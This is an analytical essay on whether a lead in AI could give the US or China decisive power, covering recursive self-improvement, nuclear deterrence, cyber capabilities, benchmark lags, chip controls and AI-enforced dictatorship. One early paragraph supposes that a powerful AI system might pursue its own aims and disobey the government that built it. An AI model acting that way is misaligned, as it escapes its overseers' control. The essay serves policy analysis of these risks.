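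The claim that the leader will decide the future depends most on whether AI can improve itself. A fusion bomb needs a fission bomb to set it off, but people still had to do all the designing, so the Soviet Union could catch up by putting enough good physicists to work. If self-improving AI made it impossible for followers to catch up this way, the lags in Bostrom's table would be a poor guide to how long a lead in AI would last, and the stakes would be higher than the comparison with the bomb suggests.

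The American bombs of 1948 also could not leave storage unless people assembled them and loaded them onto aircraft, whereas an AI system that could overcome a nuclear deterrent might pursue its own aims and disobey the government that built it. This possibility adds to the risk of catastrophe. It also lowers *D* in the earlier inequality, because it matters less which country wins if neither controls the result.

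## Whether a lead in AI can become decisive power

In past races between great powers, the follower took between a month and five years to catch up. Whether a lead of that length would be decisive in AI depends on what the leader could do with that much time. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways superintelligence might make one country dominant. It might produce a "wonder weapon" that overwhelms everything an enemy has, or it might make the leader's economy grow fast enough to change the distribution of power. The weapon could be a cyberattack, or a machine that would first have to be manufactured. Against China or the United States, the leader would also have to overcome its rival's nuclear weapons.

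All of this assumes that AI makes research much faster. The best evidence comes from AI research itself, where AI already does a lot of the work.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says "we are not there yet" about an AI that could design its own successor unaided. The amount of code is a poor measure of progress, since a laboratory could write eight times as much and produce only a slightly better model.

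Anthropic's safety policy sets a more useful threshold. The company will consider AI to have dramatically accelerated its work once overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its August risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached that point. Outsiders already had some reason to check, because METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that automated research posed very little catastrophic risk.

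In September a group of economists asked when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. In their basic model, the loop sustains itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

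where *a* is the percentage by which the pace of discovery changes when existing algorithms are 1% better, *b* is the percentage by which it rises when AI is 1% more capable, and *c* is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms are 1% better. In industries from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1 because researchers find the easy ideas first. AI therefore has to add enough through *b* and *c* to make up the difference.

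Cunningham and colleagues applied this using an index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. They calculated that for the loop to sustain itself, each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9%, based on how much AI seems to help engineers. They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger, and that it might become self-sustaining in the near future.

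A newer study found more acceleration than Anthropic had acknowledged in August. On November 5, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside the company, which had given it confidential data and access to staff. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the models' benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and estimated that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that estimate is right, progress without AI's help would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it saw no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year.

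These figures are uncertain. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and its data cover tasks that are easy to measure. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), notes that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the most important point.

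Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its twofold threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) also quotes the company's statement in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She adds that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the findings similarly, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that researchers could still hit a bottleneck.

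METR's result is consistent with the economists' result because a loop can double the pace of progress without sustaining itself. At 9% against a required 15%, the loop has 60% of the strength it needs. In a simplified version of the model, every 1% of progress that people would have made anyway leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on. The total approaches 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5, so progress would level off at 2.5 times its old pace. With 90% of the required strength, the multiple would be 10, and at full strength it would have no limit. METR's twofold speed-up is therefore compatible with either forecast, and small changes in the strength of the loop would make a great difference.

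Another of METR's findings suggests why faster research may bring much slower gains elsewhere. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. People are bad at judging their own productivity gains, and the model was too new to have affected most of the year's progress. Still, the gap between 12 and 2 is large. Linch (2026) points out in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI helpers do not by themselves bring a company more chips or data, and that all experiments must share the same computing power.

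### From a design to a working weapon

Weapons have more of these bottlenecks than software does. Linch says that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have halved the time it took to build an atomic bomb by thinking twice as fast. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers were building or running factories.

The following example shows how much this could matter. All its numbers are invented except where noted.

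Suppose a country's research runs ten times faster once its AI passes some threshold, and it gets there six months before its rival. In those six months, it does five years' worth of research. It wants a weapon that would normally take five years to design, test, manufacture and deploy. AI speeds up the design enormously, but the country still has to build production lines, run trials and train crews, so the whole program goes only three times faster and takes 20 months.

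The rival passes the threshold in month 6, which is 14 months before it has to face the weapon. By month 20 it has done almost 12 years' worth of research. The leader is still nominally five years ahead, but it has not been able to use that advantage while its rival had nothing comparable.

In general, the leader gets its weapon before the rival crosses the threshold only if

*P* / *k* < *L*

where *P* is the normal length of the weapons program in months, *k* is how many times faster AI makes the whole program, and *L* is the lead in months. How fast research goes does not appear in this formula at all, except through its effect on *k*. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

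| Assumption changed | Weapon ready | Rival crosses | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 20 | Month 6 | The rival crosses |
| The whole program goes 12 times faster | Month 5 | Month 6 | The weapon |
| The lead is 12 months | Month 20 | Month 12 | The rival crosses |
| The lead is 24 months | Month 20 | Month 24 | The weapon |
| The weapon normally takes only one year | Month 4 | Month 6 | The weapon |

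The two longer leads, 12 and 24 months, are the ends of the range that Anthropic hopes the right policies could secure by 2028. With a threefold speed-up, the result depends on which of the two the leader has. Aschenbrenner would dispute the threefold figure as too low, because he expects robots to do the factory work. But the robots would have to be built first, so a high value of *k* is more plausible in the fifth year of an industrial boom than in its first six months.

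A rival that crosses the threshold before the weapon arrives still needs a defense. If its program also goes three times faster and starts in month 6, the defense will be ready in time as long as it would normally take less than *P* − *k* × *L*, or 42 months. Otherwise the leader can use its weapon until the defense is ready. The rival might lose some time working out what the weapon is, but it could also start earlier, because building decoys or hiding missiles does not require a superintelligence.

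### A months-long lead in hacking

Most of this does not apply to software. If a government can field a new AI capability within weeks, as Anthropic expects, almost any lead is long enough to use the capability before a rival has it.

The closest real example of an AI lead becoming decisive power is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws, which Anthropic shared with selected partners in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had "suddenly mounted a fully automatic Gatling gun".

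Anthropic reported a jump in Firefox's bug fixes while arguing for tighter chip controls. The jump is good evidence that the model found real flaws, because the browser's own developers had to fix them. It is weaker evidence of what the model could do in a war, because many bugs are useless to an attacker and the people watching a military network can disconnect machines or change passwords during an attack.

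The case also shows that this kind of power is hard to keep. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw, they fix it for everyone who updates the browser, including users in China. To attack with the model, a government would have had to keep the flaws secret, leaving its own citizens exposed to anyone else who found them. Anthropic and its partners mostly chose defense, which made American systems safer but also closed possible ways into Chinese ones. Two months of exclusive access, or even eight, did not let the United States dictate terms, and there is no public sign that China gave up anything important because of Mythos.

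A lead in hacking might still last. By October, Anthropic had finished training three newer models that it had not released. If each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, a country that stays ahead could keep finding new ways into its rival's systems faster than the rival closes the old ones. A government in a crisis might also behave very differently from a company that wants customers to trust it.

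Using access to an enemy's networks is harder for an attacker than getting it. The Stuxnet computer worm, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, set the nuclear program back but did not end it, because Iran replaced the machines. Similarly, an attack that silenced an enemy's commanders would work only until they restored their communications, so the attacker would have to follow it quickly with bombs, an invasion or a coup. The political scientist James Fearon makes this point in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND published. He accepts that a country that could shut down an enemy's military networks while protecting its own would have a great advantage in a conventional war, at least for a short time.

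If both sides can break into each other's systems, he expects the opposite effect. A general who suspects someone has tampered with his radar or supply records cannot be confident that a complicated attack will work. This doubt might make both sides slightly less willing to start a war.

### Growing too big to resist

Growth is a slower route to power. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes three areas in which AI affects the balance between countries: the resources behind national power, military force (including deterrence), and a government's ability to understand and adapt to what is happening around it. OpenAI has an interest in governments taking all three seriously, but the link between wealth and power is widely accepted.

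A lead of a few months would give a country only a small economic advantage through growth alone. If two economies start at the same size and AI raises one's annual growth to 30% while the other's stays at 5%, the first is about 11% larger after six months, 53% larger after two years, and more than eight times as large after ten. If the follower gets similar AI after six months and then grows just as fast, the gap stays at 11%. Growth therefore leads to dominance only if the follower stays behind for years, or if the leader uses its early gains to stop the follower from catching up.

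Even a country with an enormous economy cannot safely conquer one with nuclear weapons. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has less than half as many people as South Korea, 7% as many as the United States, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have depended on a powerful ally to survive. Now it can deter an invasion by itself, and the United States has been unable to make it give up its weapons despite having thousands more of them.

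### What a second strike requires

North Korea can do this because a nuclear weapon can destroy a city without first defeating the army that defends it. A country with a second-strike capability only has to be sure that some of its weapons will survive an attack and reach their targets. The United States spreads its weapons among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, so an attacker would have to deal with all three almost at once.

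China had roughly 600 nuclear warheads in 2024, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile. It also had six ballistic missile submarines, and it has truck-mounted missiles that move around a very large country. Because China's arsenal is smaller, it would be an easier target for the United States with a lead in AI than the American arsenal would be for China with the same lead, although even a few Chinese warheads could kill millions of people.

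Fears that AI could expose hidden launchers or perfect missile defense predate ChatGPT. After holding workshops with nuclear and AI specialists, RAND (2018) warned that the nuclear balance depended on several conditions that might not hold. RAND worried that AI could encourage arms races or make countries more likely to use nuclear weapons in a crisis, by accident or on purpose.

### Finding everything at once

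Fearon doubts plans like Aschenbrenner's, which relies on better sensors and tiny drones, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right on the first attempt, and the attacker could not rehearse them realistically. The attack would use a great many sensors, missiles and drones, any of which could break down.

Basic probability supports Fearon's argument. Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only about a 37% chance of destroying all 100. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.9% chance against each launcher. Nobody could know before the attack whether the true chance per launcher was 99.9% or 97%.

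The defender can also make the search harder by adding decoys, keeping more bombers in the air or hiding weapons in buried stores. If new sensors made the oceans transparent, Fearon notes, countries could move their submarines into large lakes such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not follow. A lake is much smaller to search than an ocean, though, so this might help less than it seems to. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that physics limits how much useful information about a submarine's engine can travel through churning seawater to the sensors an AI would rely on.

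An attacker who could hack the weapons would not have to search for them. But nuclear weapons are old technology and not connected to the internet, and governments could isolate them further. Launch orders still have to reach the crews, and Goldstein and Salib consider this transmission a possible weak point. Fearon suggests protecting those orders with strong encryption and random code tables printed on paper.

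### A shield that lets nothing through

Missile defense faces some of the same problems. An incoming hypersonic missile can change direction unpredictably, and an attacker can send many of them along with cheaper decoys. Fearon suspects that tracking them all would soon become impossible for any computer.

Fearon also points out that nuclear weapons can be delivered without missiles. A country that no longer trusted its missiles might hide small nuclear devices in its rival's ports. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into the United States every year, and in 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Russia has already responded to American missile defenses by working on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could travel a long way underwater. Fearon considers the objection that AI would catch all the smugglers too, but he seems to doubt it.

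Aschenbrenner has a better reply than this, because the two methods can work together. If an attacker destroys some missiles on the ground and shoots down some of the rest, the average number of warheads that get through is

*N* × (1 − *f*) × (1 − *m*)

where *N* is the number of warheads, *f* is the share destroyed by the first strike and *m* is the share stopped by missile defense. Suppose all of China's 600 warheads were on missiles. A first strike that destroyed 95% of them and a defense that stopped 90% of the rest would let three through, enough to destroy three cities. If both figures were 99%, the average would be 0.06, or roughly a 6% chance that even one got through. Neither method would have to be perfect.

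But China would build more than 600 warheads, which would raise *N*, and its decoys would lower both *f* and *m*. If China also hid a bomb in an American port, the formula would not count it. The attacker would have to guess all of these numbers, and could lose cities if it guessed wrong.

Fearon writes that there are "many, many options" for countermeasures and that decoys lower the cost of some, but that restoring a deterrent might still be expensive and dangerous. He also concedes, in discussing conventional missiles, that it would help if the defender had time to adjust. In the worked example, the rival needed a defense that would normally take less than 42 months. Decoys and dispersed trucks might well meet that deadline, but a new class of submarine would not. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest against a lead of a few months and weaker against a lead of several years combined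 with an industrial boom.

### Whether a superintelligence could do it anyway

People sometimes answer every countermeasure by supposing that a superintelligence would think of a way around it. Fearon compares this to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they play. He wants the discussion to accept some limits, such as that a superintelligence could not send signals faster than light or predict the result of a coin that a general tosses in a private room to choose between plans. Fearon admits that he would have no answer to a superintelligence that could control the minds of enemy leaders. But he thinks no country could trust its own government with a machine that powerful, so racing to build it would make little sense.

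Rendall and colleagues think he dismisses the danger too easily, because a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely, as viruses were before modern medicine. They cite a comparison with gorillas planning a defense against human beings, who might prepare for every attack they could imagine and still not think of rifles.

This is a fair warning against certainty, but it gives no reason to expect that a way around deterrence exists. People would also struggle to list everything that even a superintelligence might be unable to do. The mere possibility that AI will defeat nuclear weapons is not enough to justify extraordinary risks. Each method proposed so far has several plausible countermeasures, and none has been shown to work against a prepared opponent. A lead of six months, or even a year, seems unlikely to let either country disarm the other safely. That judgment deserves much less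 confidence over a decade or more.

Trying to turn a lead in AI into decisive power could be disastrous even with little or no chance of success. A rival that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might allow more officers to launch weapons without the president's approval. Goldstein and Salib describe a more dangerous possibility, a "dead hand" that would launch unless someone regularly sent it a coded message. It could retaliate even if an attack killed the country's leaders, but it could also start a nuclear war if somebody lost the code. The country leading in AI might end up in more danger than before it began to pull ahead.

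### What nuclear weapons do not protect

Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival much better than they protect its interests abroad. The United States could not use them to stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody would have believed that an American president would risk losing New York to defend Kyiv. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a United States that lost the race to AGI could still defend its own territory but would lose the power to police the world. It could not credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, for example, and China could use better conventional forces there.

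Taiwan is a harder case because both countries care about it so much. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it has the weaker army. Better AI could still change the opening weeks of a war. If it gave China much better targeting, China might destroy American aircraft and ships in the western Pacific before they could help defend Taiwan. Washington would then have to choose between accepting the loss and accepting a much higher risk of nuclear war.

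Fearon expects AI to favor defenders once both sides have it. Attackers have to cross open ground or water, where good sensors and cheap drones can find them, and Ukraine used drones to hold back a larger Russian army. But the country that learns to use a technology first can gain territory before its opponent adapts. Azerbaijan did so with drones when it retook much of Nagorno-Karabakh from Armenian forces in 2020. A lead of a few months in AI could plausibly decide such a war, but it could not give Washington or Beijing control over the other.

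## How large the American lead is and how long it could last

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). In September, Trump put the American lead at one to two years. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) noted that Kimi K3 had by then fallen from third to ninth in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Four American companies had released newer models in the meantime.

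Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research center GovAI, recalls in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None had a clear answer. The question is hard partly because the usual measures give different estimates of the current lead.

### Votes, exam questions and hard tasks

The most quoted figure for the American lead is 2.7%, from the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) by Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University. The report declared that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", because Anthropic's best model led the best Chinese one by only that much in March. According to Fortune (2026), that was a 39-point lead for Claude Opus 4.6 over ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 on a site called Arena. Visitors to Arena send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they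 prefer, and the site turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players.

On a chess rating scale, a 39-point lead means that people would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points, or about 85% of votes, so Chinese models have improved a great deal. Expressing the gap as a percentage of the ratings means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without anybody changing a vote. Arena ratings also differ little among American companies. Anthropic's best model was 22 points ahead of OpenAI's, according to Stanford HAI. Most everyday requests are no longer hard enough to separate the best models, and a voter may not notice a mistake in a long program.

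A more recent figure comes from LiveBench, which scores models on questions with checkable answers. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 in September, compared with 83.4 for the leading Anthropic model. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that put the gap at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called the 3% gap the lowest on record. A percentage makes more sense here, though DeepSeek's model also lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's.

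A small gap in test scores can hide a large difference in ability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, using a method borrowed from examiners who compare students who have answered different questions. The odds that a model solves a task grow tenfold for every 400 points of ability. In May, CAISI rated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, but how much it raises scores depends on how hard the tasks are.

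| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.6% | 5 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 10% | 61% | 51 |
| 1% | 12% | 11 |

Two models of different ability will both succeed on easy tasks and usually both fail on the hardest, so either kind of test makes them look close. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that it is a mistake to judge all models by one fixed set.

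CAISI's results show the same pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of contest mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language and pass hidden checks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so no company can have trained its model on the answers. DeepSeek's model matched American models about two months old on the tests DeepSeek chose, but on the tests CAISI had chosen in advance it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

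CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so it isn't a neutral party. Its results for the next leading Chinese model were slightly more favorable, however. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model, which Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June, about equal to an American model from the previous December. GLM-5.2 beat Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one mathematics contest, 97.8% to 95%, but lost on PortBench, 41.7% to 80.1%.

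### The lag in months

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in scores. It measures how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now.

| Evaluator | Chinese models | What the tests measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best at each date from 2023 to 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Hacking, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | 8 months |
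| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking, software, science, mathematics | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI has the longest record, and it also found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. The last row comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch researcher Barry.

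Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on 70 separate hacking tasks and on a simulated company network that an attacker must work through in 32 steps. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on the separate tasks but nearly seven on the network. DeepSeek's model did worse on the network than an American model that was seven months older and had not been the best of its time, so "4 to 7 months" understates how far behind DeepSeek's model is. Long attacks require a model to plan and recover from mistakes for hours, which matters more in a real operation than solving one puzzle. But the institute tested fewer networks than tasks and considers the network results weaker evidence.

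The two governments' institutes also tested Kimi K3 together, a week after Axios had declared the lead gone. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well each model could build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser. The best American models built the most serious kind, which lets the attacker run any code on the victim's machine, for 20 flaws on average. Kimi K3 never did, though it scored 32% overall because the test gives credit for partial steps. It also completed the simulated network attack once in ten tries, while the two best American models did so six and seven times.

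Estimates of the lag also depend on when it is measured. A Chinese model that is six months behind on the day of its release will be ten months behind four months later if no Chinese company has released a better one. A sudden American advance also widens the gap in scores before it widens the gap in months. Early in 2026, according to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trailed the frontier by 8 points on its index and by four months. The frontier advances about 14 points a year on that index, so 8 points would normally take almost seven months. American models had probably just jumped ahead.

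None of these tests covers unreleased models. Anthropic had three by October, so the real American lead may be larger than the public one. Chinese companies may have better unreleased models too, though with fewer chips they have less reason to leave a finished model unused. For public models, a lag of six to eight months in general ability fits the evidence best, and it is probably longer for difficult work that a model must do by itself. That is well short of Trump's one to two years. In late November, Ahmed (2026) gave his own estimate in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might grow to nine months.

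### Chips, money and electricity

The American lead in chips is far larger than the lead in models. Anthropic's May paper says that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those numbers match a projection that the Council on Foreign Relations published in December 2025. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official who favors export controls, based the projection on the two companies' announced plans. The drop from 4% to 2% doesn't necessarily mean that Huawei will produce less, because the percentage would also halve if Nvidia doubled its output and Huawei's stayed the same.

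Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. Kahl puts American firms' share of the world's AI compute at 70% and Chinese firms' share at 10%, which is already a sevenfold advantage. If the two estimates measure the same thing, which is uncertain, stricter controls would raise American compute from about seven times China's to about 11.

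If the compute used for the best models quadruples every year, such ratios would put a country with a seventh of the compute about 17 months behind, and one with an eleventh about 21 months behind. Chinese models are much closer than that. One reason is that American companies split their chips among several competing laboratories and use many of them to serve customers. Another is that compute does not translate directly into ability. In Epoch's table, xAI's Grok 4 scores only two points higher than Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, although Epoch roughly estimates that xAI used over 30 times as much compute to train it. Alibaba could learn from what others had already found out, and perhaps from their models' answers.

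Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to Stanford figures reported by The Next Web (2026). The American advantage in money is certainly large, but this 23-to-1 ratio overstates it. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* warns that Chinese state funds complicate the comparison. Big companies' own budgets complicate it too. Alibaba has promised 380 billion yuan over three years, or about $17 billion a year, which is more than the whole Chinese total for private investment.

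Electricity is the one input China has more of, generating about twice as much as the United States. Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of Chinese electricity and that extra power cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Cheap power still lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips at a tolerable cost. This advantage would matter much more if Huawei could make those chips in large numbers, since American companies might by then be waiting for power.

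### How a lead leaks

Distillation has attracted the most attention. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that exchanged more than 16 million messages with it. In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency made a similar accusation against Chinese developers in general. Anthropic has a commercial reason to complain, but it also quotes a state-owned Chinese outlet that called distillation the "back door" that China's laboratories depend on.

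Distillation can begin only once the rival's model is available, and the copier still needs chips for training. It also works badly for anything the original model refuses to do. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than at other work. American companies restrict dangerous hacking requests, so a copier would find few good examples to learn from. If that is right, the lead lasts longest in the abilities that companies keep from the public, including some that matter most to armies.

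Spies and dishonest employees can steal secrets that can't be obtained through distillation. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about Google's AI chips and data centers while he was working with Chinese companies. Nobody has publicly shown that China stole a finished frontier model. Such a theft could nearly eliminate China's lag for a while, but China would have to steal later models too to keep up.

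Chinese companies have also obtained American chips despite the controls. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Renting chips was easier because American law restricted their sale but not their remote use. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in Southeast Asian data centers full of chips they could not legally have bought. A Commerce Department rule from November 2026 targets this practice, but it's too early to see its effect.

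Trump approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in December 2025 and asked for 25% of the revenue. The next month, a Commerce Department rule limited sales to China to half of what Nvidia sold to American customers. Beijing then hesitated to let the chips in because it wanted companies to buy Chinese ones. In February, Nvidia told investors that Washington had approved small amounts, but that it had earned no revenue from them and did not know whether China would allow the imports. Estimates that assume China received every chip it was allowed to buy therefore overstate how much the policy gave China. Chinese companies did want the chips. An executive at one large Chinese cloud company, quoted by Anthropic, told an interviewer that the impact of getting them would be "huge, really huge".

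The remaining leaks are legal and hard to stop:

- Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and laboratories in both countries built on it. American companies have since become more secretive, while DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish a good deal that Americans can use.
- Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. But Qian cites research that followed 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. Pay at Chinese laboratories is roughly an eighth of the American level, and scarce chips leave researchers less room to try ideas.
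- Meta published the weights of its Llama models, and researchers linked to the Chinese army used one to build a tool for military intelligence, as Reuters reported in 2024. The best open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so this leak does less to help China catch up than it once did.

### Two readings of the same record

Anthropic thinks that the export controls work and that the American advantage in chips will compound. In its view, only leaks have kept China close, and closing them would let the American lead grow to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

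The other reading is that chip restrictions don't secure the American lead. Washington has restricted chips since October 2022, and Chinese models have still stayed about seven months behind. On hacking, UK AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, and it has since narrowed. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence credits growing expertise and models designed around the chips that China can get, and he doubts that American supremacy is stable. On this view, the leader's discoveries would keep spreading through papers, products and people, whatever Washington does about chips. But a steady lag doesn't show what would have happened without the controls, which may have prevented China from catching up completely.

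The two readings may both turn out to be partly right, because a constant lag in months can hide a growing gap in ability. The gap is

*G* = *v* × *t*

where *v* is how fast the frontier advances and *t* is the lag. At 14 index points a year, a lag of seven months is worth about 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If AI research doubled the pace to 28 points a year, as METR's findings at Anthropic make conceivable, the same seven months would be worth 16 points. Followers would be keeping up by the calendar while falling behind in what their models could do. That would help the leader most in hacking and least in weapons that take years to build.

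Evidence from the next two years should favor one reading over the other.

| Evidence | If controls widen the gap | If followers keep up |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model matches Mythos Preview's score of 57% on the Chrome test | After April 2027, more than a year later | By early 2027 |
| CAISI's overall lag for the best Chinese model in 2028 | 12 months or more | Still 4 to 8 months |
| Chinese models trained after the new rule on rented chips | Come later or improve less | Arrive on schedule |
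| Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's in 2027 | Near the forecast 2% | Several times higher |

The first result will come soonest. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and a Zhipu co-founder has promised that China will match it by the end of the year. The third will be harder to interpret, because American companies are trying to stop distillation while Washington is restricting chip rentals. If Alibaba and ByteDance, which rented chips abroad, slow down much more than Chinese companies that didn't, lost access to chips is the more likely cause. If they all slow down together, the loss of American models to copy may matter more.

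## Whether it matters who leads

A lead in AI is worth great sacrifices only if the other country would do something much worse with it. This difference is *D* in the earlier inequality, and most people who give speeches about the race assume that it is large. The best argument for a large *D* is Aschenbrenner's, that a dictatorship with advanced AI might never fall. If he is right, the leading country's political system could matter more than anything else about that country.

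### Why dictators have needed other people

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees in 1989 and roughly twice as many informers, in a country of 16 million people. Even that was not enough to keep control once people stopped cooperating. On October 9, 1989, about 70,000 protesters marched through Leipzig, and the armed police and troops waiting there let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In May 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but his refusal did not save the protesters because other commanders obeyed.

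The robotic army and AI surveillance that Aschenbrenner describes would remove much of this dependence. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) add in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that loyal AI systems could replace the officials who run the state. AI could store a regime's values and copy them unchanged, as a constitution or scripture does, but it could also enforce them.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman asked how long this could go on in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). A digital mind can keep many copies of itself, compare them, and restore any that have changed, much as computers correct errors in stored data. They conclude that an institution run by such minds could pursue the same goals for millions of years. This conclusion concerns what would be technically possible, and it assumes that people can give AI exactly the goals they intend. The institution would also have to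 be too strong for any outside power to overthrow.

A regime could do enormous harm without lasting nearly that long. A dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year has about a 13% chance of surviving a century. If AI cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, that chance would rise to about 90%, although the regime would still probably fall within a thousand years. To last forever, a dictatorship would need a yearly risk that keeps shrinking toward zero, but it could last several generations with a low, constant risk, and that would be enough for quasi-existential stakes.

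*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A police state controls people by threatening them, but it cannot put an AI agent in prison, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense. Automation would also leave the regime with many unemployed and angry citizens. This last point is fairly weak, because angry crowds mostly bring down governments when soldiers refuse to shoot, and an automated army would remove that possibility.

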